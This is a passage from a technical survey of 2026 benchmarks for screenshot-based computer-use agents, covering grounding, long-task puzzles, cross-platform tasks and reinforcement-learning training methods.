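XLANG Lab also changed tasks and scoring between the June and August versions, which may explain some of the improvement since June, though better models probably explain most of it. In Anthropic's comparison, Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 55.7 percent and Opus 5 had 70.6 percent. The two models are only 0.1 points apart on OSWorld-Verified. The best result on that older test had reached 90.2 percent by August, according to Yutori, leaving little room for improvement.

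Agents have become faster too. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model often works at "superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). In OpenAI's simulation of OSWorld 2.0, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. People take a median of about 96 minutes, but Astra often leaves part of the work undone.

In OpenAI's results, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests grounding on high-resolution screens of professional software, rose from 76.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 92.7 percent with GPT-6 Astra, so the error rate fell by about two thirds. On OSWorld 2.0, the share of the partial score that the agent failed to earn fell by only a fifth, from 34.3 to 27.4 percent. If missed targets had caused most of the lost credit, this drop should have been larger. The comparison is rough, because the two tests use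 different screens and an agent on OSWorld 2.0 can often correct a missed click or use code instead.

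## OSWorld-Pro and ComponentBench: finding the step that failed

Step-by-step studies of agent runs show that the strongest agents of 2026 still have trouble with sliders, crowded pages and controls that need a particular sequence of actions. Agents also often repeat an action that isn't working. Ordinary clicks no longer seem to be the main weakness of the strongest agents, but some weaker models still miss many of the buttons they aim for.

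### Scoring every subgoal in OSWorld-Pro

A benchmark that checks only the final result gives a zero both to an agent that fails at the start of a task and to one that fails at the very end. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these failures by dividing 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task. In one task, the agent has to prepare a quarterly business review by building a spreadsheet with a bar chart, writing a report that uses the figures, and making slides that include the chart. Later subgoals depend on earlier ones, so an agent that can't make the chart can't put it on a slide.

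For each step in the recorded runs, annotators labeled which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Wang and colleagues used the resulting 67,264 labels to test automatic judges. They chose GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and it then scored the models below.

A task counts as completed if the agent finishes every subgoal that was possible. The other columns show how often each type of action made progress toward a subgoal. All figures are percentages.

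| Model | Tasks completed | Clicks | Drags and pointer moves | Keyboard | Scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7 | 92.5 | 74.3 | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7 | 86.3 | 41.0 | 89.2 | 84.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7 | 89.0 | 73.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8 | 86.9 | 66.5 | 73.7 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.0 | 83.1 | 76.8 | 73.4 | too few |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 38.7 | 54.8 | 48.1 |
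| MiniMax M3 | 28.9 | 39.0 | 24.2 | 78.2 | 66.6 |

Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4 percent on OSWorld-Verified, so these tasks are somewhat harder for it. The top four models' scores are too close to rank, because each model attempted the tasks only once and the margin of error is about 5 points.

An action can make no progress without being an error. The annotators' rules count most checking of finished work as no progress, and even an accurate click makes no progress if the plan is wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's keyboard actions made progress less often than Claude Opus 5's, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed more of the possible subgoals (93.1 percent to 85.6 percent) and used fewer steps per subgoal. The judge is also less reliable on progress than on completion. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the annotators, it scored 74.7 for progress, while human reviewers scored 94.1. Differences of a few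 points in the table therefore mean little.

The gap between MiniMax M3 and the leading models is far too large to explain this way. Wang and colleagues found that M3 often failed at basic clicks, such as missing the X when it tried to close a window. Claude and GPT-5.6 rarely made such mistakes. M3 had scored 75.2 percent on OSWorld's familiar screens, but that performance didn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. It did worst on unfamiliar versions of Linux and other desktop interfaces, completing 10.1 percent of the tasks.

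### Steps that lead nowhere

Wang and colleagues report how many steps each model took on each kind of subgoal, but they don't give each model's rate of irrelevant actions.

| Model | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per failed subgoal | Steps per impossible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.9 | 8.2 | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.9 | 28.7 | 39.8 |
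| MiniMax M3 | 21.2 | 64.3 | 80.7 |

Claude Opus 5 gave up fairly quickly on impossible subgoals, such as one requiring a menu option that doesn't exist. But in one run where it completed every subgoal, it also spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal, which a test of the final result would not have detected.

Failures also cluster in particular tasks. If Claude Opus 5's 85.6 percent success rate applied independently to each subgoal, it would complete about 25 percent of tasks with nine subgoals. It actually completed 75.7 percent of the tasks. This is consistent with subgoals depending on each other, since an early failure can prevent several later successes.

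### ComponentBench: one control at a time

Developers build web pages from ready-made components such as sliders, date pickers and menus. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 97 types of component, with 30 tasks for each. One task shows three similar tables, for orders, invoices and payouts. The agent has to filter the invoices by payment status and currency, then click that table's "Apply" button.

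The tasks need little planning or memory, so most failures come from operating the component. A person needed a median of two steps and an average of 4.8 seconds, while agents could take up to 20 steps. A program checks the final state of the page, and choosing the right filters without clicking "Apply" counts as a failure.

Guan and colleagues compared three inputs using the same software and step limit. The screenshot-only agent clicked by coordinates. The other two agents also received a screenshot, one with an accessibility tree and the other with Set-of-Mark labels, and chose elements by identifier. The table shows the percentage of the 2,910 tasks that each agent completed.

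| Model | Tree and screenshot | Set-of-Mark | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 73.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 |

The accessibility tree raised GPT-5 mini's score by 34 points, but GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher without it. This is some of the clearest evidence that the tree's value depends on the model. The comparison is fairer than most, although the two setups differ in how the agent acts as well as in what it sees. Training an agent for graphical interfaces doesn't guarantee success. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small native computer-use model, completed only 12.6 percent of the tasks when run in its own screenshot-only software.

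GPT-5.4's average score doesn't show how much worse it does from screenshots on crowded pages. With no clutter around the component, it completed 86.1 percent of tasks from screenshots and 81.6 percent with the accessibility tree. With medium clutter, it completed 72.6 percent from screenshots and 82.3 percent with the tree. Across all six models, medium clutter lowered the screenshot-only score by 14.3 points and the score with the tree by 0.2. Real business software is often crowded, so the tree may help more there than it does on average.

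The models might do better with their makers' own tools. Guan and colleagues used OpenAI's ordinary chat interface instead of its computer-use tool, and the screenshots showed no mouse pointer.

### The components that cause trouble

The next table averages the six models' success rates, in percent, for some groups of components.

| Component group | Tree and screenshot | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|
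| Buttons, links and navigation | 96.1 | 83.1 |
| Pop-ups and other overlays | 91.0 | 80.7 |
| Date and time pickers | 76.2 | 59.4 |
| Drag and drop | 72.1 | 57.4 |
| Text and code editors | 67.8 | 46.4 |
| Sliders, color pickers and similar controls | 53.8 | 56.2 |

Screenshot-only agents did especially badly with editors and date pickers. The accessibility tree helped considerably with both, but it didn't help with sliders. Many of the hardest components need only one or two actions from a person. Averaged over every kind of input, agents succeeded on 24.4 percent of tasks that involved resizing table columns, 38.3 percent of those with a divider between two panes, and 39.9 percent of those with sliders that set a range.

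One task shows why sliders are hard. GPT-5.4 mini, working from screenshots, had to drag a server's load meter to 42 percent. It chose the right meter at once, but the bar was only about 100 pixels wide, so each pixel changed the value by about one percentage point. The agent overshot and undershot, tried ever smaller movements, and ran out of steps with the meter at about 28 percent. An accessibility tree could have given the agent the current value, but the agent would still have had to work out how far to drag.

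Menus and pop-ups that open on top of each other cause a different problem. Guan and colleagues compared planned difficulty with actual failures and found that the number of layers correlated more strongly with failure when agents used screenshots (0.29) than when they used the accessibility tree (0.11). With right-click menus, agents could usually find the option they wanted but had more trouble keeping the menu open long enough to use it.

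Guan and colleagues also classified 8,864 failed runs from five models, combining all three inputs:

| Main cause | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|
| Couldn't set a slider or similar control to the right value | 20.2 |
| Lost a temporary state, such as an open menu or selected text | 19.9 |
| Didn't save or confirm the change | 11.6 |
| Chose the wrong target | 11.2 |
| Repeated actions without another clear cause | 11.2 |
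| Didn't know how to operate the component | 9.6 |
| Other causes | 16.3 |

These shares depend on how the failures were classified. The software that assigned them started with a likely cause for each type of component and then looked for evidence in the run, which may have inflated the first category. When a language model instead classified the failed runs of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it attributed 31.6 percent of them to a wrong target. Its categories didn't include slider errors, so it put those failures in other categories.

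### ScreenSpot-Pro and rare screen sizes

ScreenSpot-Pro tests only whether a model can find a target. *GTA1* (2025) reports that its screenshots come from 23 professional programs, including design and scientific software, at resolutions of up to 3840 by 2160 pixels. The model gets one click for each of 1,581 items, and the click must land inside the target's box. The scoring program that *Bel* (2026) uses checks only the click's position, so an answer can be marked correct even if the model names the wrong type of action.

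The best models now find most of these targets. *GroundingPI* (2026) and *GroundAnything* (2026) both report 93.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra, close to OpenAI's figure of 92.7. OpenAI also lists Claude Fable 5 at 87.3 percent. Results for smaller or older models vary widely. *MHVF* (2026) lists published scores ranging from 31.0 percent for a method based on OS-Atlas to 87.9 percent for GPT-5.5 with software that zooms in on parts of the screen. A system combining UGround-V1-7B with a small Gemini model scored 54.6 percent.

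Zooming helps with small icons but doesn't solve the problem for every model. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), Qwen3-VL's accuracy on icons in computer-aided design programs rose from 14.1 to 40.6 percent when it could zoom in on parts of the screen.

In *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025) object that ScreenSpot-Pro is artificially difficult because few people use such high screen resolutions. Their own test, OSWorld-G, uses common screen sizes of up to 1080p. The models they tested did worst on precise actions, such as placing the cursor between two characters.

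GPT-6 Astra scores lower on OSWorld-G, at 86.7 percent, so high resolution isn't the only thing that makes grounding hard. The score may be lower partly because 54 of OSWorld-G's 564 items ask for something that isn't on the screen. The right response to those items is to refuse, which almost none of the models did in 2025.

### How accurate models still make costly misclicks

Small error rates compound over a long task, as the *pⁿ* formula shows. Most misses waste only a step or two, but grounding test scores don't separate harmless misses from damaging ones.

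In a ComponentBench task, GPT-5 mini had to drag the role "Editor" into a list of assigned roles. It grabbed the row above and assigned "Admin" instead. It later moved "Editor" but never removed "Admin". In a real system, that mistake could give someone administrator rights. *OS-Omni* likewise lists selecting neighboring buttons and wrong spreadsheet cells among the typical mistakes of screenshot-only agents.

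Misses may also recur in the same places. *ScreenHaystack* (2026) tested models on large screenshots, with the same targets placed at points across a 40-by-40 grid. The models had "blind zones", areas where they were consistently less accurate. If a button the agent needs is in one of these areas, trying again may not help, even if the model's average accuracy is high.

ScreenSpot-Pro also leaves out much of what makes clicking hard in practice. Its targets don't move between the screenshot and the click, unlike the drifting pop-up in OSWorld 2.0, and the model never has to drag anything or detect a missed click.

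### What happened in runs marked as failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, by Dong, Ma and colleagues, audits 150 runs marked as failures and also covers what agents did after a mistake. The benchmark was wrong in 23 of those runs, or 15.3 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 10 to 22 percent). One OSWorld task, for example, asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. The audit didn't include runs marked as successes, so it can't show whether the benchmarks' overall scores are too low.

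Another five cases were unclear, which left 122 real failures:

| Type of failure | Number | Share (%) | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking results | 48 | 39.3 | Repeating an action that changed nothing (36 cases) |
| Planning | 43 | 35.2 | Repeating a failed plan (20 cases) |
| Carrying out actions | 17 | 13.9 | Choosing the wrong place or control (9 cases) |
| Other or unclear | 14 | 11.5 | |

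Grounding was the main cause of about 7 percent of the failures. In one run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

These figures describe older agents, because the runs came from public archives and most of the web runs were from a 2025 collection. The causes are less certain than the verdicts. Two language models reviewed every run, and their agreement on the cause was moderate, at 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People reviewed every case where the models disagreed.

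### The same mistake under different labels

An agent might aim for an "Apply" button, miss by a few pixels, and repeat the same click until it runs out of steps. OSWorld-Pro would classify these as clicks that made no progress. Guan and colleagues would probably attribute the failure to clicking the wrong target, because they treat repetition as a symptom. More than half of their failed runs ended in a loop, whatever the underlying cause. Dong and colleagues would probably count the run as a checking failure, because the plan was sound and the agent didn't notice that its clicks had no effect.

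This difference could greatly change how important grounding appears. If all 36 cases of useless repetition in the audit had begun with a missed target, grounding would have played a part in 45 of the 122 failures, or 37 percent. The true share is probably lower, since an agent can also keep clicking the right button when the page doesn't respond.

The meaning of "grounding" varies too. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) calls grounding from screenshots a "persistent bottleneck", but it counts any reasoning that doesn't match the screen as a grounding failure. Misreading a disabled button as a working one would therefore count, even if the agent's click landed where it intended. In Gou and colleagues' analysis of UGround, the same mistake would be a planning error.

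The tasks also differ. Each ComponentBench task gives exact instructions for a single control, which leaves little room for planning errors. The benchmark's failure shares therefore don't apply to long tasks, where an agent also has to decide what to do and remember what it has done.

Comparing two versions of Claude avoids the problem of labels. In OSWorld-Pro, 86.3 percent of Opus 4.7's clicks made progress, compared with 92.5 percent of Opus 4.8's. For drags and pointer moves, the share rose from 41.0 to 74.3 percent. Average steps per task fell from 99 to 67, but the share of tasks completed rose only from 76.7 to 77.7 percent. Better pointer control seems to have saved Opus 4.8 time more than it prevented failures. Wang and colleagues allowed 250 steps per task, so the agents usually had time to recover from a bad click. With a tighter limit, the same improvement might have raised the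 completion rate more.

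## LongPuzzleBench and OS-Omni: long tasks from screenshots alone

By late 2026, the best models could carry out tasks of several hundred actions using only screenshots and coordinate actions. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of the 16 puzzle sets in *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). In *OS-Omni*, which uses ordinary programs on computers and phones, the two best models completed about two thirds of the tasks. They beat people on Linux but did much worse on iPhones. Neither benchmark includes results for agents that read text, so measuring how much the screenshots themselves held agents back requires other experiments.

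### Puzzles that a legal move can ruin

LongPuzzleBench has 114 levels in six browser-based puzzle games. Zhang and colleagues group them into 16 objectives, each of which is one game at one difficulty. All but one of the objectives require the agent to solve three to ten levels in order. An agent that gets stuck on a level can't skip it to try the later ones.

The agent receives one sentence telling it which game and difficulty to complete. It has to open the game, work out the rules and decide when to restart a level, all within an hour. The one human player who tried the benchmark solved every objective, using a median of 204 clicks, drags or swipes per objective and 2,500 for the longest.

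In two of the games, a legal move can make a level unsolvable. In Bolt Unscrew, screws hold boards in place, and the player removes the boards by moving the screws to free holes. A screw that moves without releasing a board uses up a hole. Once no hole is free, the level is lost, but the game gives no notice of this and just stops accepting moves. Nut and Bolt, in which the player sorts colored nuts into stacks, has similar traps. In the other four games, a bad move only makes the solution longer.

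### Scores with screenshots and coordinate actions

The main measure is the objective success rate. An objective counts only if the agent solves all its levels. Zhang and colleagues first average the objectives within each game and then average the six games. GPT-6 Astra failed only the hard version of Bolt Unscrew, which is one of that game's two objectives, so its score was

(5 × 100 + 50) / 6 = 91.7 percent

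The unweighted share of objectives solved would be 15 out of 16, or 93.8 percent. The weighting can matter more for other models, because Truck Escape's single objective counts as much as all five Nut and Bolt objectives combined.

The table shows each general-purpose model's objective success rate, with the number of objectives it solved in parentheses. In the second setting, the agent could also write and run code.

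| Model | Coordinate actions only (%) | Code allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.7 (15) | 91.7 (15) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.8 (13) | 80.0 (13) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.1 (11) | 88.3 (14) |
| Kimi K3 | 56.7 (8) | 70.6 (10) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9 (8) | 67.2 (9) |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 53.9 (8) | 76.1 (11) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 48.3 (7) | 45.0 (6) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.0 (6) | 39.4 (5) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33.9 (4) | 36.1 (4) |
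| GLM-5.3-Flash | 33.9 (4) | 39.4 (5) |

Without code, GPT-6 Astra solved the ten hard levels of Maze Paint in 273 moves and the ten hard levels of Color Connect in 315 gestures. This is some of the strongest evidence that a screenshot-only agent can sustain a long task, because the agent had no terminal or files to fall back on. However, each model attempted each objective only once.

With coordinate actions only, seven of the ten models solved no objective above medium difficulty. They solved 70 to 100 percent of the easiest levels, so they could operate the games, but they solved only 9 to 48 percent of the harder ones. Small failure rates also add up over a series of levels. Kimi K3 solved 92.6 percent of the levels it reached in the ten-level objectives. By the *pⁿ* formula, it would complete ten in a row about 46 percent of the time, and it completed all ten in four of eight attempts.

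Zhang and colleagues also tested four models trained to turn screenshots into coordinate actions, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and three versions of Qwen3-VL. The models completed no objectives and solved eight levels in 64 attempts. This suggests that training a model to click in the right place isn't enough for a long puzzle. Such training may still be useful, because these models are older and mostly smaller than the others, and their software kept only the two latest screenshots.

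### What code changed

In the second setting, agents could use programs to analyze screenshots and search for a solution, but they still had to play through the mouse and keyboard. Six models scored higher with code, three scored lower, and GPT-6 Astra's score stayed the same.

Code mainly saved time. On the hard levels of Maze Paint, GPT-5.6 Sol without code made 47 to 84 tool calls per level and ran out of time on the tenth. With code, it copied the board into a program, searched for a route and replayed the swipes, usually in three or four calls per level. It finished all ten levels in about 18 minutes.

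An ordinary search program did the planning, so the higher score doesn't mean that the model had become better at planning. The search needed an accurate copy of the board, so the higher score suggests that reading the board wasn't the main obstacle in this game. But the agents didn't always rely on the model's own reading. Some used programs to examine the pixels, and some queried the page's geometry, so this setting isn't strictly screenshot-only.

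Code didn't solve the hardest puzzles. No agent in either setting cleared more than four of the eight hard levels in Bolt Unscrew.

### One lost level of Bolt Unscrew

The first hard level has 24 boards, and a known solution takes 16 moves. In its first three moves, an agent did as well as the solution, removing four boards and keeping two holes free. The solution's next move releases three more boards and opens another hole. The agent instead filled the two remaining holes and lost with 20 boards still in place. It followed the same losing path in 10 of 12 retries.

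The agent may have misread the puzzle, for example by overlooking a second screw that held a board in place, or it may have seen the puzzle correctly but failed to consider what would happen once the last hole was full. Across all the retries in this game, agents made 55 moves that filled the last hole and lost the level. In 28 of them, the agent predicted in its stated reason that the move would release a board. Either misreading or poor reasoning could produce that prediction. The other 27 look more like poor planning, because the agent filled the last hole without predicting any release.

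Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.6 Sol in 24 lost positions to see what it would do next. In 16, it attributed the rejected moves to clicks that had missed or failed to register. It restarted successfully in only eight positions, but in 23 when the researchers told it that normal play couldn't complete the board.

Coordinate clicks probably contributed to this confusion. They come with no confirmation, so a missed click can look the same as a move that the game rejects. An agent that could select the screw by an identifier could rule out a missed click, but it would still have to work out why the game had rejected the move.

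Restarting didn't lead to a better plan. None of 153 attempts that began from a lost position completed the level within five minutes, even when the agent restarted. In a comparison of retries, all 126 failed, whether the agent kept its history, received a summary it had written itself, or started with no memory of the failure. In the 24 summaries the researchers examined, the agent always wrongly blamed its clicks or missing screenshots and never noted that the free holes had run out.

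Not knowing the rules explained only some of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. When it received a card with each game's rules, the share of rules it could state correctly rose from 43 to 88 percent, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50 to 60 percent.

The human player also lost often, reaching a dead end in 52 of 69 attempts at Bolt Unscrew levels. On the fourth hard level, the player lost at first, changed the opening and succeeded on the third attempt. When allowed to use code, GPT-6 Astra made the same kind of early mistake five times before it succeeded on its eighth attempt.

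Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents judge moves by visible progress instead of by the options those moves leave open, and that reading the screen more accurately probably wouldn't fix this. The evidence for poor planning is good, but the researchers never gave an agent the board as text, which would have directly tested how much misreading contributes to the failures. Most of these follow-up tests also used GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-6 Astra may fail for different reasons.

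### Experiments that replace the image with text

Other researchers made this comparison, and their results suggest a larger role for perception. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-32B the same puzzles as text and as images. At the easiest level, the model solved about 12 percent of them from images, roughly a third of its success rate with text. At the two hardest levels, it solved almost none in either format.

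*VisGym* (2026) reports that when tasks were presented as text, models did better on all but one of those compared and repeated useless actions much less often. In their audit, Dong, Ma and colleagues count loops as failures to check results, but some loops may start because the agent can't see clearly what has changed. In Maze Paint, once four fifths of a board was painted, 30 percent of valid moves in failed attempts returned to an exact earlier state, compared with 6 percent in successful ones.

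Recent frontier models still benefit from text in a more complicated setting. In *LiveCraft*, Xie, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on long survival tasks in the three-dimensional game Minecraft. In one experiment, the agents used a mouse and keyboard, and the game paused while the model was thinking. Adding a text description of the player's position, health and possessions to the screenshots raised every agent's average score by 2.3 to 17.4 points out of 100.

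Three agents did even better with text alone. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 38.4 with screenshots, 38.6 with text and 55.8 with both, so each gave it information that the other lacked. Some of the gain may come from details such as the player's exact position, which are hard to judge from a screenshot.

Xie, Hong and colleagues also replaced the mouse and keyboard with simple commands for actions such as mining a block. This changed the scores by less than 10 points in either direction when the agents worked from screenshots, but raised three of the four agents' scores by 28 to 48 points when they had an accurate text description of the world.

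A task's length can also be separated from the planning it requires. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) reports that two newer frontier models solved 18 of 100 maze tasks, and that solution length affected them far less than it affected older models. Neither solved any maze that contained a switch. Working out what an unfamiliar object does was apparently harder for them than making many moves. The study proposes a text version of the same mazes as future work.

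### OS-Omni: six platforms

OS-Omni, from November 2026, has 300 tasks. Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web have 48 each, and the other 12 combine an Android phone with a desktop computer. In one type of combined task, the agent edits a note on the phone, moves it to the computer, uses it to build a document and sends the results back. Many tasks use imitation services for banking, shopping or travel, and a program checks the final records.

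Outside the web tasks, people needed an average of 67.5 steps per task, compared with about 15 on the original OSWorld. They took about 200 seconds on average, far less time than OSWorld 2.0's tasks require. Agents could take up to 300 steps, or 650 for tasks that combine two devices.

The table shows the success rates of people and the four best models, in percent.

| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
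|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 95.8 | 62.5 |
| Web | 76.9 | 70.8 | 87.5 | 81.3 | 22.9 |
| Android | 72.6 | 81.3 | 77.1 | 66.7 | 41.7 |
| Windows | 78.4 | 62.5 | 66.7 | 58.3 | 22.9 |
| macOS | 79.8 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 39.6 | 16.7 |
| iOS | 75.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| Phone and desktop | 83.3 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Average | 77.3 | 68.5 | 66.1 | 58.6 | 30.4 |

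Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra only because the average gives the 12 combined tasks the same weight as each set of 48. Astra completed 201 tasks and Opus 200. Of the other five models, GLM-5.3 averaged 23.5 percent, Kimi K3 22.0 and Qwen 3.8 Max 13.1, while two smaller Qwen models completed almost no tasks.

The Linux results show that agents using only screenshots can succeed more often than people on tasks of this length. They are clearer evidence than the OSWorld 2.0 scores, where agents did much of the work through code. OS-Omni's desktop agents also wrote Python, but their code could only control the mouse and keyboard, and they were instructed to work through the visible interface. The human scores came from people with basic computer skills who hadn't seen the tasks before, so an expert might do better.

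Opus completed 85.4 percent of the Linux tasks but only 41.7 percent of the iOS tasks. All the agents worked from screenshots on every platform, so screenshots alone can't explain the gap. Phones have different controls, such as wheels for picking dates, and the models may have had less training on Apple's systems or be worse at reading unfamiliar screens. The tasks also differ between platforms, although people did about equally well on each platform.

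### No accessibility-tree results

OS-Omni favors screenshots over accessibility trees partly because the trees come from a different system on each platform and vary in completeness and accuracy. Its software can also give agents a tree, a tree with a screenshot, or Set-of-Mark labels, but the paper reports no scores for these. Running the same models on the iOS tasks with a tree would show whether better information about the screen reduces the gap.

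The developers list the kinds of mistakes that screenshot-only agents make. The last column below is a judgment about whether a good text description would probably help.

| Type of failure | Typical mistake | Would text help? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target | Selects a neighboring button or the wrong cell | Often |
| Understanding the screen | Misreads text, a label or the state of the task | Often, except with pictures and diagrams |
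| Keeping track | Forgets copied values or repeats a finished subgoal | Rarely |
| Saving the result | Makes a visible change but doesn't save, export or send it | Rarely |
| Timing and pop-ups | Acts before loading finishes or types into a dialog | Sometimes |
| Entering text | Uses the wrong field, or the on-screen keyboard covers it | Often |
| Moving files | Transfers an incomplete or wrong item | Rarely |

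The developers name wrong targets, lost information, unsaved results and problems with timing or the platform as the most frequent types of failure. They don't report how often each type occurred, so we can't tell from the list what share of failures comes from using screenshots.

Some of the forgetting probably comes from the agents' software, which by default gave each model only the current screenshot and the three most recent steps. A text-reading agent with the same limit would have the same problem.

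Two failed runs show how an agent can lose track of a task. In an imitation bank, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. On a travel site, an agent made five confirmed bookings, but one was a duplicate and one requested booking was missing. The number of bookings looked right, so the agent could find the mistake only by comparing them with the original request.

### What puzzles leave out

Reading the screen no longer prevents the best models from completing long tasks in simple, stable interfaces. In the puzzles, most of the information an agent needs is on the board, so success depends heavily on planning. In OS-Omni, the agent has to carry information between programs and sometimes between devices. GPT-6 Astra did much better on the puzzles than on OS-Omni, which suggests that memory is a greater problem in ordinary computer work. But the way the software handles history may explain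 part of the difference. In LongPuzzleBench, the general-purpose models kept their full history until it no longer fit in the context window, and then it was summarized. Running OS-Omni with the same history handling would test this.

The puzzles also don't change until the agent acts. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) presents 100 short games in which the screen keeps changing, such as one where the agent has to type a code on a rotating keyboard. Using only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, GPT-6 Astra passed 9 percent of them at normal speed and 75 percent when the game paused until the agent acted. It passed 31 percent at normal speed when it could write programs to monitor the screen and click for it. OSWorld 2.0's drifting pop-up causes the same difficulty, though most office programs wait for the user.

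More time isn't always enough. In LiveCraft, no agent fully completed any of the 29 standard tasks from screenshots in real time, and pausing the game didn't enable any of them to complete a survival stage. GPT-6 Astra scored low there partly because it ended all 16 of its screenshot-based survival runs with most of the time left.

Office work has other demands that puzzles lack, such as finding facts in long documents and responding to instructions that change during the task. Mistakes can also be harder to undo than in a puzzle, where a player can restart a lost level.

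## Three remedies: training by acting, adding a command line and managing context

Developers have tried three main ways to make GUI agents more reliable on long tasks: training the model on whole attempts at tasks in running programs, giving it a command line as well as the screen, and changing the software that decides what the model sees at each step. All three have raised success rates. A trained agent can still work with anything that has a screen, while a command line helps only where the software allows one. Some ways of managing context need only screenshots, but others need access to the computer's files.

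### From grounding models to native models

In many newer screenshot agents, a single native model does the work of both SeeAct-V's planner and UGround. Version 1.0 of UI-Venus, from the Chinese company Ant Group, had separate models for grounding and for operating phones. Version 1.5, which Gao, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe in the *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report*, is a single model that takes a screenshot and outputs the action itself. It is also trained to answer [-1, -1] instead of guessing a position when a request refers to something that isn't on the screen.

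Gao and colleagues still train specialists for grounding, websites and phones, but all three start from the same model, so the team can merge them into one. Averaging the specialists' weights lowered the largest version's success rate on AndroidWorld by 2.3 points. A more selective method, which ignores weight changes that are small or conflict between specialists, raised it by 2.1 points. The merged model completed 77.6 percent of the tasks from screenshots alone, compared with 44.0 percent for GPT-4o with UGround-V1-7B and 80.0 percent for people. Newer base models probably account for much of the improvement over the GPT-4o agent.

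A native model also suits training on whole tasks, because a reward for finishing the task can improve both its planning and its clicking at once. Gou and colleagues couldn't have trained GPT-4o this way, since they had no access to its weights.

### Why training on single steps falls short

Developers often start by training a model to imitate recorded tasks. The recordings contain few mistakes, so the model learns little about recovering from them. After a wrong click, it may face a screen unlike any in its training data and make further mistakes.

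Hu and colleagues cite a result that, in the worst case, the damage grows with the square of the task's length. A simple case shows why. Suppose an agent has a small probability *q* of making a mistake at each of *H* steps, and a mistake spoils every later step. The expected number of spoiled steps is then roughly

*qH²* / 2

With *q* = 0.001, this is about half a step in a 30-step task but 45 steps in a 300-step task.

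Another method rewards the model for each step that matches a recording, with credit for the right type of action and for coordinates near the recorded ones. Gao and colleagues found that during this training the share of correct steps kept rising, but the share of completed tasks peaked and then fell, both on phones and on the web. They conclude that a model doesn't learn to combine steps into a finished task from rewards for single steps. The model may also have been learning the annotators' habits.

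### How online reinforcement learning works

In online reinforcement learning, the model learns from the results of its own attempts in running environments. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's MAI-UI team, describes a version for attempts of more than 100 steps:

1. Software starts several copies of an environment, and the current model attempts the same task in each.
2. When an attempt ends, a verifier checks the final state of the environment. The verifier is a program written for that task, and it gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.
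3. Software compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group.
4. Training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and the actions in below-average attempts less likely.

The comparison uses a formula from a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. For attempt *i*, the advantage is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *r̄*) / (*s* + *δ*)

Here *rᵢ* is the attempt's reward, *r̄* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *δ* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

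If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is a particular problem for long tasks, which a weak model may never complete.

The MAI-UI team therefore uses most of its computing power on tasks that the model sometimes completes. It occasionally retries tasks the model has never completed and moves them into full training once an attempt succeeds. It also keeps checking mastered tasks in case the model gets worse at them. *VH-GPO* (2026), a paper on training agents in general, proposes a way to learn from groups of attempts that all failed. A stronger model takes over partway through a failed attempt and finishes the task. Software then looks for the earliest point on that path from which the weaker model can succeed alone.

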